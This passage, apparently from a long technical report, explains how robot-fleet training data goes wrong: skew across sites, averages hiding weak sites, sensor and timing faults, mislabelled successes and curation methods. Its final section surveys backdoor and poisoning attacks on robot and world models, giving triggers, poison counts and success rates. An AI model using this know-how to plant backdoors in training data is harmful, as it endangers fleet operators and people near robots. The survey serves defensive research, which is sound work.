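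*π0.5* (2025) tested the same idea on wheeled household robots, which put dishes in sinks and made beds in mock homes. The researchers trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations, using the same number of distinct training samples for each. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. Both of these versions did much worse without the other training data, such as recordings from other kinds of robot, so variety in the homes was not enough on its own.

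Neither experiment tested a lopsided dataset, such as 10,000 recordings from one warehouse and 50 from each of 31 others. Their results suggest that once the first few dozen recordings from the large set had covered what robots could learn there, the rest would add little for a new site. More recordings could still help robots in the original warehouse by capturing rare events. Single-site data can also do harm, as when AgiBot's policies nearly stopped working after training on corrections from one robot.

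One possible reason is the shortcut that Xing and colleagues produced on a robot arm, which followed the camera position instead of the instruction. They also found signs of this problem in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In their example, the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, a task in one laboratory's recordings, but all three policies consistently reached for a Coke can, a task found only in another laboratory's recordings. Measurements of the images showed that each part of the collection has little variety and barely overlaps with the others, so the background can show which part an image came from.

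In a fleet, this could make a robot fail when its own site changes. Suppose one customer's robots mostly handle boxes under white light and another's mostly handle bags under yellow light. A model might learn to use a box grip whenever the light is white. The model would pass tests at both sites until the first customer started selling something in bags.

### How an average hides a weak site

Suppose a fleet does 95% of its work at large sites, where it succeeds 99% of the time, and 5% at small sites, where it succeeds 80% of the time.

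| | Large sites | Small sites | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 99% | 80% | 98.05% |
| Failures | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| Tasks in a random test of 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The overall success rate of 98.05% is within one percentage point of the rate at the large sites, but the failure rate at the small sites is 20 times as high. The small sites do a twentieth of the work and produce more than half of the failures. As in the warehouse example, a small gain at the large sites could hide a regression at the small ones.

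An average score can hide how a model fails as well as where. In the NAVSIM experiment, DiffusionDrive's score fell by 6 points on unfamiliar streets. Most of that drop came from more plans failing completely rather than slightly worse driving everywhere. The share of plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average score of the other plans fell only from 92.5 to 91.1.

Reporting results for each site keeps the fleet-wide average from hiding a decline at small sites, and engineers can do this easily for sites that are already running by using logs from normal work. Measuring each site's results is harder before a release. A random test of 1,000 tasks includes about 50 from the small sites, so their measured success rate is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, engineers would need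 about 1,100 attempts with each version at the small sites. Getting that many by drawing tests at random from the whole fleet would take about 22,000 attempts per version. Engineers can avoid most of these extra attempts by testing small sites more heavily than their share of the work.

Even then, they would be treating all small sites as one group. With 20 small sites, the random test would contain only two or three tasks from each. If the company checked 200 sites separately, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm at each, it would get about ten false alarms after an update that had changed nothing. It would then have to retest those sites or use a stricter threshold, which would miss more real problems. Rare situations are even harder to check, because a city's overall success rate can hide problems such as Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped school buses in Austin.

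### Reweighting the data already collected

Once a company knows that a site is weak, the cheapest response is to train more often on the recordings it already has from there. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, automated this choice for robot data. Their program starts from the usual weighted sum of errors but lets the weights change during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_i w_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

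As before, $L_i$ is the error on source $i$, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model trained beforehand on the data in their original proportions. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total, while the weights move towards the sources where its error exceeds the reference model's by the most. Engineers then use these weights to train the final policy from scratch.

The reference model prevents unlearnable data from getting most of the weight. Suppose the model's error is 0.50 at site B, where the reference's is 0.35, and 0.90 at site C, where the recordings are so erratic that the reference's is 0.89. A rule based only on the model's error would favour C. The difference is 0.15 at B and 0.01 at C, so the weight goes to B. But if the reference performs poorly at a small site because it was trained on so little data from there, the model can match it and still perform poorly.

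On two large robot datasets, policies trained with these weights did 38% better on average than with uniform weights and 32% better than with weights chosen by experts. But automatic weighting can also go badly wrong. In one test, the researchers gave part of a dataset random actions, which no model can learn to predict. When they scaled the real actions in a common but unsuitable way, the random part received 94% of the weight, because the real actions were smaller and so produced smaller errors. When they gave the actions in both parts the same average and spread, the random part's share fell to 16%. In a fleet, a site whose robots recorded movements on a different scale could be given too much weight for the same reason.

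Another option is to discard weak recordings, but *ProMix* (2026), a more recent reweighting method, keeps them all because pruning may remove data from minority sources. Reweighting also has limits. If 50 recordings from one site receive half the training weight, the model trains on each one so often that it may memorise them. In the example of the robots stopping 1.0 m or 2.0 m from an obstacle, no choice of weights would give both sites the right distance.

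### Collecting where data are thin

New recordings can supply information that a model's weights lack. When Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their German-trained detector on ten labelled scenes from Waymo's data, its score rose from 11.9% to 70.9%. They also tried a correction that uses only the average size of cars in the new place, which a company could get from sales figures, and no labelled scenes from there. They resized the cars in the German training data to match and continued the training, which raised the score from 11.9% to 53.3%.

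Such corrections need testing. In a cruder version, the researchers added the difference in average size to every box the detector predicted, and its score on data from Miami and Pittsburgh fell from 27.7% to 9.0%. The detector had already partly adjusted to the larger cars in that data, so the fixed addition could make its boxes too big.

When robots confuse the site with the task, the most useful new recordings link the sites. Xing and colleagues did this by recording a third object from both camera positions. Generating the missing views by computer, which takes no robot time, gave a success rate of 0.55 on unseen pairings, compared with 0.75 for the real recordings. *CityGen* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving, training models first on synthetic city scenes and then on real recordings from Singapore. The models are then tested in Boston.

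How widely a company should spread its data collection depends on where it wants the model to improve. If Tesla wanted FSD to work in the Sunset District, sending dozens of drivers there made sense, since the NAVSIM results suggest that a model can gain a lot from drives along the same streets. If it wanted better left turns everywhere, the robot-arm experiments suggest that sending a few drivers to each of many neighbourhoods would have worked better. The second plan costs more to organise, and it might look worse at first because driving improves less in any single neighbourhood.

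### A different model for each site

A company can also adapt its model to each city instead of using one model for everyone. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues adapted their Boston driving policy to Singapore without any recordings of Singapore drivers. They simulated traffic using the city's map, speed limits and traffic density, and trained copies of the policy against each other. They rewarded reaching the goal and penalised collisions and leaving the road, while keeping the policy close to its original, human-like driving. The success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version they tested. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 36% to 0.9%.

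The practice took 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which is little enough computing to repeat for every city. Practising in Boston helped much less in Singapore than practising on Singapore's own map. But the simulator gives the policy the exact positions of roads and vehicles, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when cameras misread unfamiliar streets. The researchers also note that maps may leave out parking areas and don't capture local customs.

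The SparseDrive experiment tested a lighter form of adaptation, in which the model keeps adjusting itself while it runs in the new city. This removed between 10% and 36% of the extra path error in Singapore, and helped least in Holland Village, where the initial error was largest. Because the model keeps changing, the one in the car is no longer exactly the one that engineers tested. *RoCA* (2025) avoids this by making the original model more robust. With its added module, a model trained in Boston had a collision rate of 0.211% in Singapore without any adaptation, less than half the rate of the same kind of model without the module.

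Separate models require more testing. A company with 50 adapted versions has to check all 50 after each update to the shared model, and the sites with the least data are the hardest to test. An improvement learned at one site reaches the others only if engineers add it to the shared model. But a mistake learned during local adaptation doesn't spread to other sites unless the site's recordings go into the shared training data.

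## Faulty recordings and wrong labels

Some recordings are wrong because of a sensor fault, a software error or a tired operator's mistake. This problem is different from skew, since a skewed dataset can consist entirely of accurate recordings. AgiBot and its partners had to guard against one such error in their 96-robot run.

### An action paired with the wrong observation

The robots in that run sent camera images to cloud servers, which sent back short sequences of actions. If the program controlling a robot crashed while waiting for a reply, the system would start a replacement, which could then receive the old reply. If the replacement carried out those actions, the robot would be responding to a scene that no longer existed. If it also recorded them, the episode would pair actions with an observation they weren't computed from. *Learning from Fleet Experience* points out that neither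 mistake raises an error, so the model would train on the mismatched pairs without anyone noticing.

To prevent this, every request includes the sending program's identity, the episode number and the step number, and the reply repeats all three. A replacement program has a new identity, so it discards any reply to the old one. Each episode also stays at the robot site until an operator has labelled it, so a crash deletes a half-finished episode instead of sending a fragment to the training store.

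Crashes and other local faults were common enough to make the identity checks worthwhile. Robots lost only 1.3% of their time to the run's 30 faults, but a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, counting faults that began within two minutes of each other as one. Nineteen of the 30 started in a computer or the network. The researchers don't report what happens to a policy trained without the checks.

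By a rough estimate, isolated false pairs would have done little harm. If each of the 30 faults had left one stray second of actions, the total would be 30 seconds in about 660 robot-hours. A lasting shift between observations and replies would be worse. Messages wait in first-in, first-out queues, so without the checks a replacement program might match the leftover reply to its first observation, the next reply to its second, and so on. Every later action from that robot would then be one step late.

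### Errors that average out and errors that don't

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether it varies from one recording to the next. Suppose the right action is $a^*$ and recording $i$ contains

$$a_i = a^* + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the same in every recording and $e_i$ varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A model that learns the average of $n$ such recordings is off by $b$, plus a random part of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 10$ mm, 100 recordings reduce the random part to 1 mm, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.1 mm. If $b = 10$ mm, no number of recordings reduces it. More data only makes the model more consistent about the wrong position.

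*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a policy trained on contaminated demonstrations that let go at an angle of 11.3°, varying by only about 1.5°, and succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. The best reference policy let go at 15.1° and succeeded in 19. The bad policy had learned one wrong angle precisely. It still worked at two cup positions, so a short test at those positions would have missed the fault.

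Averaging across a fleet can shrink a constant error on one robot. If one of 50 robots records positions 10 mm off and the model can't distinguish between the robots, the shared error is 0.2 mm. If all 50 have the same calibration fault, the shared error is 10 mm. A model that can identify the faulty robot, perhaps by its slightly tilted camera view, may learn a correction that suits that robot but becomes wrong when a technician straightens the camera.

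Wrong labels behave differently from random errors in position. If 5% of labels are wrong, collecting ten times as much data still leaves 5% wrong. The model can often cope if correct labels clearly outnumber wrong ones in every kind of situation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have the wrong label, and 60 of the 1,000 were recorded in dim light. If the mistakes are scattered randomly, about three of the dim-light episodes are mislabelled. If a labelling program makes all its mistakes in dim light, 50 of the 60 are mislabelled, and more recordings made in dim light will reinforce the error.

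### Sensors and clocks

Public robot datasets contain many such faults. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) lists corrupted files, inconsistent gripper units, recordings with identical values for the robot's state and action, and a delay of about one second in AgiBot's public Beta dataset. Inspectors for *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), another robot dataset, looked for flickering, colour shifts, frozen camera views and shaking arms.

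Flicker and electrical noise cause mostly random errors, but a smeared lens, a bent camera mount or a gripper that reports its opening in the wrong unit causes a systematic error that affects every recording from that robot in the same way. A frozen camera pairs a single image with hundreds of different actions, which could train the model to ignore that camera.

Timing errors occur even when every sensor works. A camera may timestamp a picture some time after taking it, and joint readings may arrive late. With ordinary hardware, these delays can reach tens of milliseconds, according to *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026). If an arm moves at half a metre per second, a 50-millisecond mismatch puts the hand 25 mm from where the image shows it.

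A fixed delay is a systematic error, while a varying delay is a random one that averaging doesn't fully repair. If some recordings show the gripper closing slightly early and others slightly late, the averaged motion closes the gripper gradually, which may let the object slip. *Realtime-VLA V2* likewise warns that training on unaligned signals produces blurred trajectories.

Engineers can remove a fixed delay once they have measured it. *DexUMI* (2025), a system that records human hand movements for robots to copy, measured each camera's delay by filming a screen that showed the computer's clock as a changing QR code. It calculated the time between the clock reading in the picture and the picture's arrival, subtracted the screen's own delay, and removed the result from every recording. Other datasets leave the delay unknown. Nobody has measured the offset between the camera and the motion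 sensors in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of phone videos of skilled work. It does report that 5.5% of its episodes contain an unusually long gap between frames. Software can find these gaps from the file's timestamps, but it can't find a constant offset that way.

Automatic checks catch some faults more easily than others. An audit in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) marked 135 of 10,208 hours of robot data (1.3%) as invalid. One of its checks looks for sudden jumps in speed and acceleration, which would catch a glitch more easily than a sensor that is always 10 mm off. According to the paper, the figure is not evidence that all defects are gone or that policies trained on the remaining data work better.

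### Failures recorded as successes

Robots often judge their own attempts with a simple automatic check, which can miss failures, as the barcode scan does when a second shirt is stuck to the first. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied such mistakes in a simulator, where the true outcome is known. The study varied the position and friction of the objects so that a two-armed robot sometimes failed, and kept 500 episodes per task that a crude check had accepted. Of these accepted episodes, 47.6% were actually failures when the task was passing a cube from one arm to the other, and 31.8% were when it was inserting a peg. The tasks were made difficult on purpose, so these figures are not estimates of how often working robots mislabel episodes.

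Bedi then trained programs to find the false successes. A program that used only the movement of the joints caught 97% of them in the cube task but 65% in the peg task, where it also rejected 19% of the real successes. A program that used an image of the final scene caught 99% in the cube task and 94% in the peg task. He considers the joint figures optimistic because they depend on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which noise in a real robot's sensors would hide.

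False successes are systematic when the check misses the same kind of failure every time. A fleet that trains on its own recorded successes can make these failures permanent. Suppose robots succeed in 60% of attempts, seat the peg badly but pass the check in 10%, and visibly fail in 30%. The training store keeps the first two groups. A model that reproduced their proportions exactly would succeed 86% of the time and seat the peg badly 14% of the time. The recorded success rate would be 100%, so further rounds of training would change nothing. AgiBot avoided this problem by having operators judge each episode.

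The written instruction can be wrong too. An episode labelled "place bottle in box" might show the robot only picking the bottle up. Such an episode looks fine on video and passes ordinary quality checks. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares each episode with the 30 most similar ones, separately for each camera and for the joint readings. It also compares the episode with the average recording of every task. It then combines the results, giving less weight to cameras whose evidence is ambiguous, and flags the episode if the most likely task differs from the instruction.

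The researchers changed 30% of the instructions in a real-robot dataset of 2,980 episodes. When the program caught a wrong instruction, it proposed the right replacement 97.9% of the time. In simulation, it also did well when the wrong labels were concentrated in one group of similar episodes per task. But the program relies on most similar episodes having the right label, so if a site had mislabelled nearly every episode of one kind, the comparison would favour the wrong label.

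### Clumsy demonstrations and corrections

A person who takes over from a robot may hesitate, overshoot or grab an object awkwardly. Hesitations are partly random because they differ from one intervention to the next. Habits and misunderstood rules cause systematic errors. For example, a remote worker who has misunderstood a rule can repeatedly give a robotaxi the same wrong answer. Time pressure adds to the problem because people intervene in difficult situations, for which the fleet may have few other recordings.

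An older experiment shows that the effect of clumsy demonstrations depends on the model being trained. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people of varying skill steer simulated robots. One task was to place a square nut on a rod. A simple imitation model trained on 100 episodes from the two best operators succeeded 58.7% of the time. Adding 100 episodes from the two worst operators lowered this to 46.7%, but it raised the success rate of a model that also used recent observations from 66.0% to 73.3%.

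The second model could probably interpret slow or hesitant movements better by looking at what came before them. Even so, it reached 84.0% with 200 episodes from one experienced operator, so it still did better with good data than with mixed data. In 2021, two standard reinforcement learning methods did worse than simple imitation when the researchers gave each method one successful and one failed human attempt from each starting position.

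### Scoring episodes by their effect on the robot

Newer methods test a trained policy and work out which episodes led to its successes and failures, rather than judging how skilful each episode looks. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Demo-SCORE. The researchers train a policy on all the demonstrations and have the robot attempt the task at several stages of training. They then train a small classifier to tell moments in successful attempts from moments in failed ones. They test it on attempts from a different stage of training, to guard against it memorising one policy's quirks. They then run the classifier on the human demonstrations and discard those with low average scores.

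All the demonstrations in the Demo-SCORE experiments had succeeded, but some were hard for a robot to copy. When the robot had to pick up a pen, for example, Demo-SCORE tended to remove episodes in which the person had gripped the edge of the cap. Across four tasks on real robots, the average success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points.

CUPID, a method by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), estimates the effect of each episode more directly. It gives episode $\xi$ the score

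$$\text{score}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R_j}{T}\sum_{a'\in\tau_j}\sum_{a\in\xi} I(a',a)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is one of $m$ test attempts, each $T$ steps long, and $R_j$ is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $I(a',a)$ estimates how much extra training on the recorded action $a$ would raise the probability of the robot's action $a'$. It does this by comparing two directions in the space of the model's parameters:

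$$I(a',a) = -\nabla\log\pi(a')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(a)$$

The first gradient is the change that makes $a'$ more likely. The rest, including the minus sign, is roughly the change that extra training on $a$ would cause, where $\ell$ is the training error and $H$ describes how that error curves. An episode gets a low score if it encouraged the robot's actions in failed attempts. For example, if it contributes 0.3 to each of three failures and 0.5 to one success, its score is $(0.5 - 0.9)/4 = -0.1$. Engineers don't have to remove each episode in turn and retrain the model to get these scores. For the tasks on real robots, 25 test attempts were enough.

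In one of those tasks, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. It could pull horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Most horizontal pulls in the training data happened to have a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and the upper book fell. CUPID traced these failures to the horizontal pulls with a white background and removed many of those pulls from the training data.

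These calculations take a lot of computation for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses them enough to score the training data of π0, the model that AgiBot also used. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut the work from 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. It ranks each episode by its effect on its own task and on the others, so that no single task loses most of its data.

| Method | Test | Episodes removed | Success with all data | Success after filtering |
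|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Simulated peg task, average of six datasets | 16–67% | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| CUPID | Book task on a real robot | 50% | 44% | 84% |
| ATHENA | Six tasks on real robots | 33% | 60.0% | 68.0% |

ATHENA produced 12 more successes in 150 trials, a gain that could be due to chance. The comparison with other filters is stronger evidence. Removing a third of the episodes at random lowered success to 50.0%, and keeping only those that best met expert quality standards lowered it to 47.3%.

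### Wrong, or rare and needed?

An episode can look odd because something went wrong or because it shows a rare situation. Agia and colleagues tested this by having a robot tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the training episodes showed the robot sliding the bin, and the rest showed it lifting the bin into position first. They then redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time.

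Filters based on quality wrongly rated the lifting episodes as worse because they varied more, so the retrained policy still relied on sliding. CUPID connected the failures to the sliding episodes, and with the data it selected, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. It could make that connection only because the test attempts used the altered bin. With an ordinary bin, sliding would have worked, and the results would have given CUPID little basis for favouring lifting. A fleet operator that tests only at its largest sites could therefore discard the episodes that its small sites need.

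Some datasets contain little worth removing. In the simulated task with the square nut, removing almost any episode made the policy worse, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. CUPID also scores each episode separately, so if only two episodes show how to free a jammed drawer, each may look dispensable because the other is still there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can narrow the range of situations a policy can handle, and they recommend it for the final stage of training rather than for building a broad model.

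Another approach is to compare the data with a few trusted episodes. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) score each recorded moment by its closest match in the trusted set, so a useful movement can score well even if it resembles only one trusted example. When they kept the best individual moments, the selection filled up with grasps and lost other movements and alternative ways of succeeding. So they average the scores over each episode and keep or discard the whole episode. In a fleet, a skill missing from the trusted set could still score badly.

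Comparing robots at the same site can also help identify faulty recordings. If odd episodes come from one robot while the others behave normally, a technician should check its sensors. If every robot at the site produces them, the cause may be a slippery floor or unusual goods, in which case removing the episodes would leave the model unprepared for that site. But a fault shared by all the robots there would produce the same pattern, and an attacker could make malicious episodes look ordinary.

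Marking suspicious data is safer than deleting it, because a filter can be wrong. The *Data Pyramid* audit left every flagged frame in the files and added a validity mark, so a later user can apply a different rule. It also warned against joining the frames on either side of a removed stretch. Joining them would create a movement no robot made and add new false pairs.

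## Deliberately poisoned robot data

An attacker chooses or alters episodes to change how the model behaves, whereas a worn gripper or a tired operator spoils them by accident. In most poisoning experiments the aim is a backdoor, which changes the robots' behavior only when a trigger is present, so their everyday results look normal.

### Who could do it

An attacker has to get episodes into the training set and later make the cue appear in front of a robot. A customer can supply bad episodes without touching any software, because its staff arrange the scenes the robots record and may also take control of the robots. An outsider who hijacks a robot could alter its recordings before they reach the central store. A paid data supplier, such as a company whose workers steer robots remotely, produces and delivers whole datasets.

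Attackers who contribute to open datasets need the least access. The community collection for LeRobot, a free software library for robot learning, comprised 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. Bühler and Schutera point out in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) that nobody guarantees that its contributors have good intentions.

Strangers also contribute simulated objects. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection in which outside accounts had contributed 2,268 of 3,358 object models, with more than 4.29 million downloads. Each object has a visible shape and a separate, simpler shape that the simulator uses to calculate contact. The platforms' published rules cover malware, copyright and file formats, but not whether the two shapes match. When the researchers altered only the contact shape, the trained policies still worked in the altered simulator,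 but their success rate on real hardware fell by an average of 62 percentage points across three objects. This attack doesn't involve fleet recordings, but it requires only an ordinary user account.

Making the cue appear can be as easy as typing a word or putting a cup on a table, and it could happen at any site in the fleet, including one that contributed none of the poisoned episodes.

In all the experiments below, researchers attacked their own robots, simulators or models. None of these studies documents anyone poisoning a commercial robot fleet, but the researchers weren't investigating companies' fleets, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. A company might also fail to notice a backdoor whose cue hasn't appeared yet.

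### Three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones

Bühler and Schutera taught a low-cost robot arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They trained smolVLA, a small open VLA, on 320 clean episodes of 15 seconds each. They also trained two more versions on the same data, one with a single poisoned episode added and the other with three. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction began with the made-up command "!Imperio", and the recorded actions held the arm in one fixed position.

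Each version then had 120 trials on the real arm, 30 with a normal instruction and 90 with the cue word at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction.

| Poisoned episodes | Success without the cue word | Success with the cue word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned episodes, less than 1% of the training set, made the robot fail all 90 trials that used the cue word. It locked into the fixed position instead of reaching for the brick. The word had the same effect in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although it had always come first in training. Without the word, the robot worked about as well as before, so an ordinary test or a staged release would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

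The result for a single poisoned episode is less clear. Even the clean model succeeded in only 25 of 90 trials (27.8%) when the word was present, probably because it had never seen such an instruction. The poisoned episode can therefore explain the drop from 25 successes to 6, but not the whole drop from 50%. The drop from 25 to 6 is too large to be luck in the trials alone, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of it could come from chance differences between training runs.

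The two poisoned models also failed in different ways. On recorded test episodes, the model trained with one poisoned episode predicted movements about as accurately with the cue word as without it. It still moved the real arm in roughly the right direction but rarely finished the task. The model trained with three poisoned episodes had learned to output the fixed position.

Thirty trials give only a rough measure of ordinary performance. At a success rate of 50%, the uncertainty is about 18 percentage points either way, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. Bühler and Schutera also point out that they tested one task, one model, one type of robot and one cue word, all in a laboratory. They don't know whether three episodes would be enough in a much larger dataset.

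### Making a robot do a different task

Making a robot perform a task the attacker chose is harder than making it fail, because the robot has to approach, grasp and place an object correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AttackVLA* by poisoning 4% of the demonstrations. Their cue combined the word "magic" with an object in view. In simulation, three VLAs performed the attacker's task in an average of 58.4% of trials. On a real arm, one of these models did so in 50% of trials, for example by putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate when the instruction called for something else. The same model succeeded at its ordinary tasks 60% of the time.

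Simulated results don't always carry over to real robots this well. The same researchers tested an older backdoor that makes the gripper open. With that model, it worked in more than 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on the real arm.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed fewer poisoned demonstrations in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, replacing just 5 of 500 in one simulated set of tasks. When an extra cup appeared in the scene, the robot ignored its instruction and put the cup on a plate in 86.4% of trials. Without the cup, it completed its ordinary tasks in 95.2% of trials. Across four vision-language-action models and four sets of tasks, the robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials.

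The researchers also trained one model to do four tasks on a real robot arm, using 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations per task. When the cue was present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cue, it completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a model trained only on clean demonstrations.

A customer who can only upload recordings could not reproduce this attack exactly, because Huang and colleagues also controlled the training. They updated one set of parameters with clean data and another with poisoned data, to stop the clean demonstrations from outweighing the few poisoned ones. They also used the model's internals to adjust the look, size and position of the cue, which mattered more than separating the parameters. The robot completed the attacker's task in 68.8% of trials with the adjusted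 cue and a single shared set of parameters, but in 20.4% with separate parameters and an unadjusted cue. An outside data supplier could still study the model's internals if the company had started from a public model.

The comparison methods in the same study are closer to what a customer or supplier could do. One of them, GoBA, mixes poisoned demonstrations into the training data. At 1% poisoning, it led robots to complete the attacker's task in only 13% of trials, averaged over the four models. But the robots failed their instructed task in 80% of trials with the cue, compared with 13% for clean models. They nearly always moved towards the cue object, then tended to fail while carrying or placing it. A customer or supplier who poisoned a few episodes might therefore disrupt robots much more easily than control them.

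Results for the same attack can also vary a lot between studies. Huang and colleagues tested the method from *AttackVLA*, by Li and colleagues, on OpenVLA, a widely used open model. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked in 10.6% of trials. *AttackVLA* had reported 61.1% for the same model with 2% poisoned. The smaller share of poisoned data is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two teams also set different target tasks, so neither figure is a general success rate for poisoning at that level.

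### A starting pose as the cue

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly unusual starting position of the robot's joints as the cue, which shows that a cue doesn't have to be visible to the cameras or appear in the instruction. In the paper's scenario, the attacker is a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to set the arm to particular positions.

The researchers tested the attack on a real arm with five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They poisoned about ten of the 100 recordings for each task and trained five different models on each. When the arm started in the pose chosen to trigger the attack, it failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the task and model. From a normal start, its success rate was at most 3.7 percentage points below that of a model trained on clean data.

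Guo and colleagues count any failure with the cue as a success for the attack. This matters little in their physical tests, because the poisoned models failed at most 21.4% of the time without the cue. It matters more in simulation, where the robots failed in 80% to 90% of trials with the cue for most sets of tasks. On the longest tasks, a small policy called ACT failed in 45.7% of trials with the cue and 51.7% without it, so there is no sign that the backdoor worked there.

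Guo and colleagues show a legitimate use of the same technique. The owner of a dataset can plant a harmless response to a particular pose and later test whether someone else's model has learned it. Their test ranked the correct pose first among several candidates in 97.3% of cases. A warehouse customer that had refused to share its recordings might use this method to check whether its supplier had trained on them anyway.

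The four studies measured different things on real robots:

| Study | Cue | Poisoned data | Result with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | 3 episodes with 320 clean | Robot failed in 100% of trials |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting pose | 10% | Robot failed in 89.5–98.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Object | 2 demonstrations per 200 clean | Robot did the attacker's task in 57.5% |
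| Li and colleagues | Word and object | 4% | Robot did the attacker's task in 50% |

### Safe recordings that mislead a world model

In these attacks, someone who watched a poisoned episode closely might notice the robot doing the wrong thing. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to avoid such detection by targeting a world model, which predicts what a robot's cameras would record next, as Tesla's simulator does. Developers can use a world model to turn a few real recordings into many artificial ones.

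The imagined attacker sells recordings of robots working safely, but slightly changes the colours in the video frames. A policy trained directly on these recordings would be safe. Harm occurs only if a developer feeds the recordings to a world model, which then generates something different from what the developer asked for.

The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model that generates video from a starting image and a written instruction. They built scenes with nine dangerous objects, such as a bottle of oil near a stove or a fork near a plate meant for the microwave. The instruction always asked for something safe. For each object and condition they generated 20 attacked videos and counted those in which the robot did the dangerous task instead. Averaged over the nine objects, the results were:

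| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The attack worked better when the instruction was vague and the camera position was unfamiliar. A developer can write more specific instructions, but the seller of the recordings chooses the camera position. Success also varied widely by object. Under both conditions together, the attack succeeded in every video with a gun but in only 5% of those with oil.

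A person checking the generated videos could still miss the problem. In many successful attacks, the dangerous object changed into the safe one on screen. In one video, a cheese grater became a steak just before the arm picked it up. The video seems to show a robot handling food, but the same movements would take a real robot to the grater.

Rathbun and colleagues showed that the world model can produce bad training videos, but they did not get as far as poisoning a VLA with them. Objects in the videos sometimes appeared from nowhere, and the program that works out a robot's actions from video did badly on the new scenes. Nobody has yet shown that a VLA trained on such videos learns the backdoor.

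The researchers did complete the whole chain with reinforcement learning, in a simple simulated task where an agent has to get around a wall. The agent practised inside another world model, and the researchers added a cue to 5% of the starting images. On those images, the world model's predictions failed unless the agent took one particular action, so the agent learned to take that action when it saw the cue. Across five training runs, the poisoned policies did the task as well as clean ones when the cue was absent, but headed for a corner and failed when it was present. A third world model resisted the original method, so the researchers had to change the attack and alter 25% of the starting images.

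All of these attacks required access to the world model's internals. An attacker could realistically get that access with a public model such as Cosmos, which few robot companies could afford to replace with their own. It would be harder to get with a private simulator like Tesla's.

### Does the number or the share matter?

In AgiBot's 96-robot run, the average robot supplied about 1% of the episodes. A single hijacked robot could therefore have supplied a large enough share of bad data for the poisoning to work in some of these experiments. In a fleet of 10,000 equally busy robots, it would supply 0.01%. Large fleets are much safer than small ones if the success of poisoning depends on the share of bad data, but their size gives them little protection if it depends on the number of bad episodes.

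The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from a language-model study by Souly and colleagues. In that study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

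But the threshold isn't always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs with a small language model that uses software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the result depended on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data. The same could be true of robots, which is another reason to repeat the single-episode experiment with several training runs.

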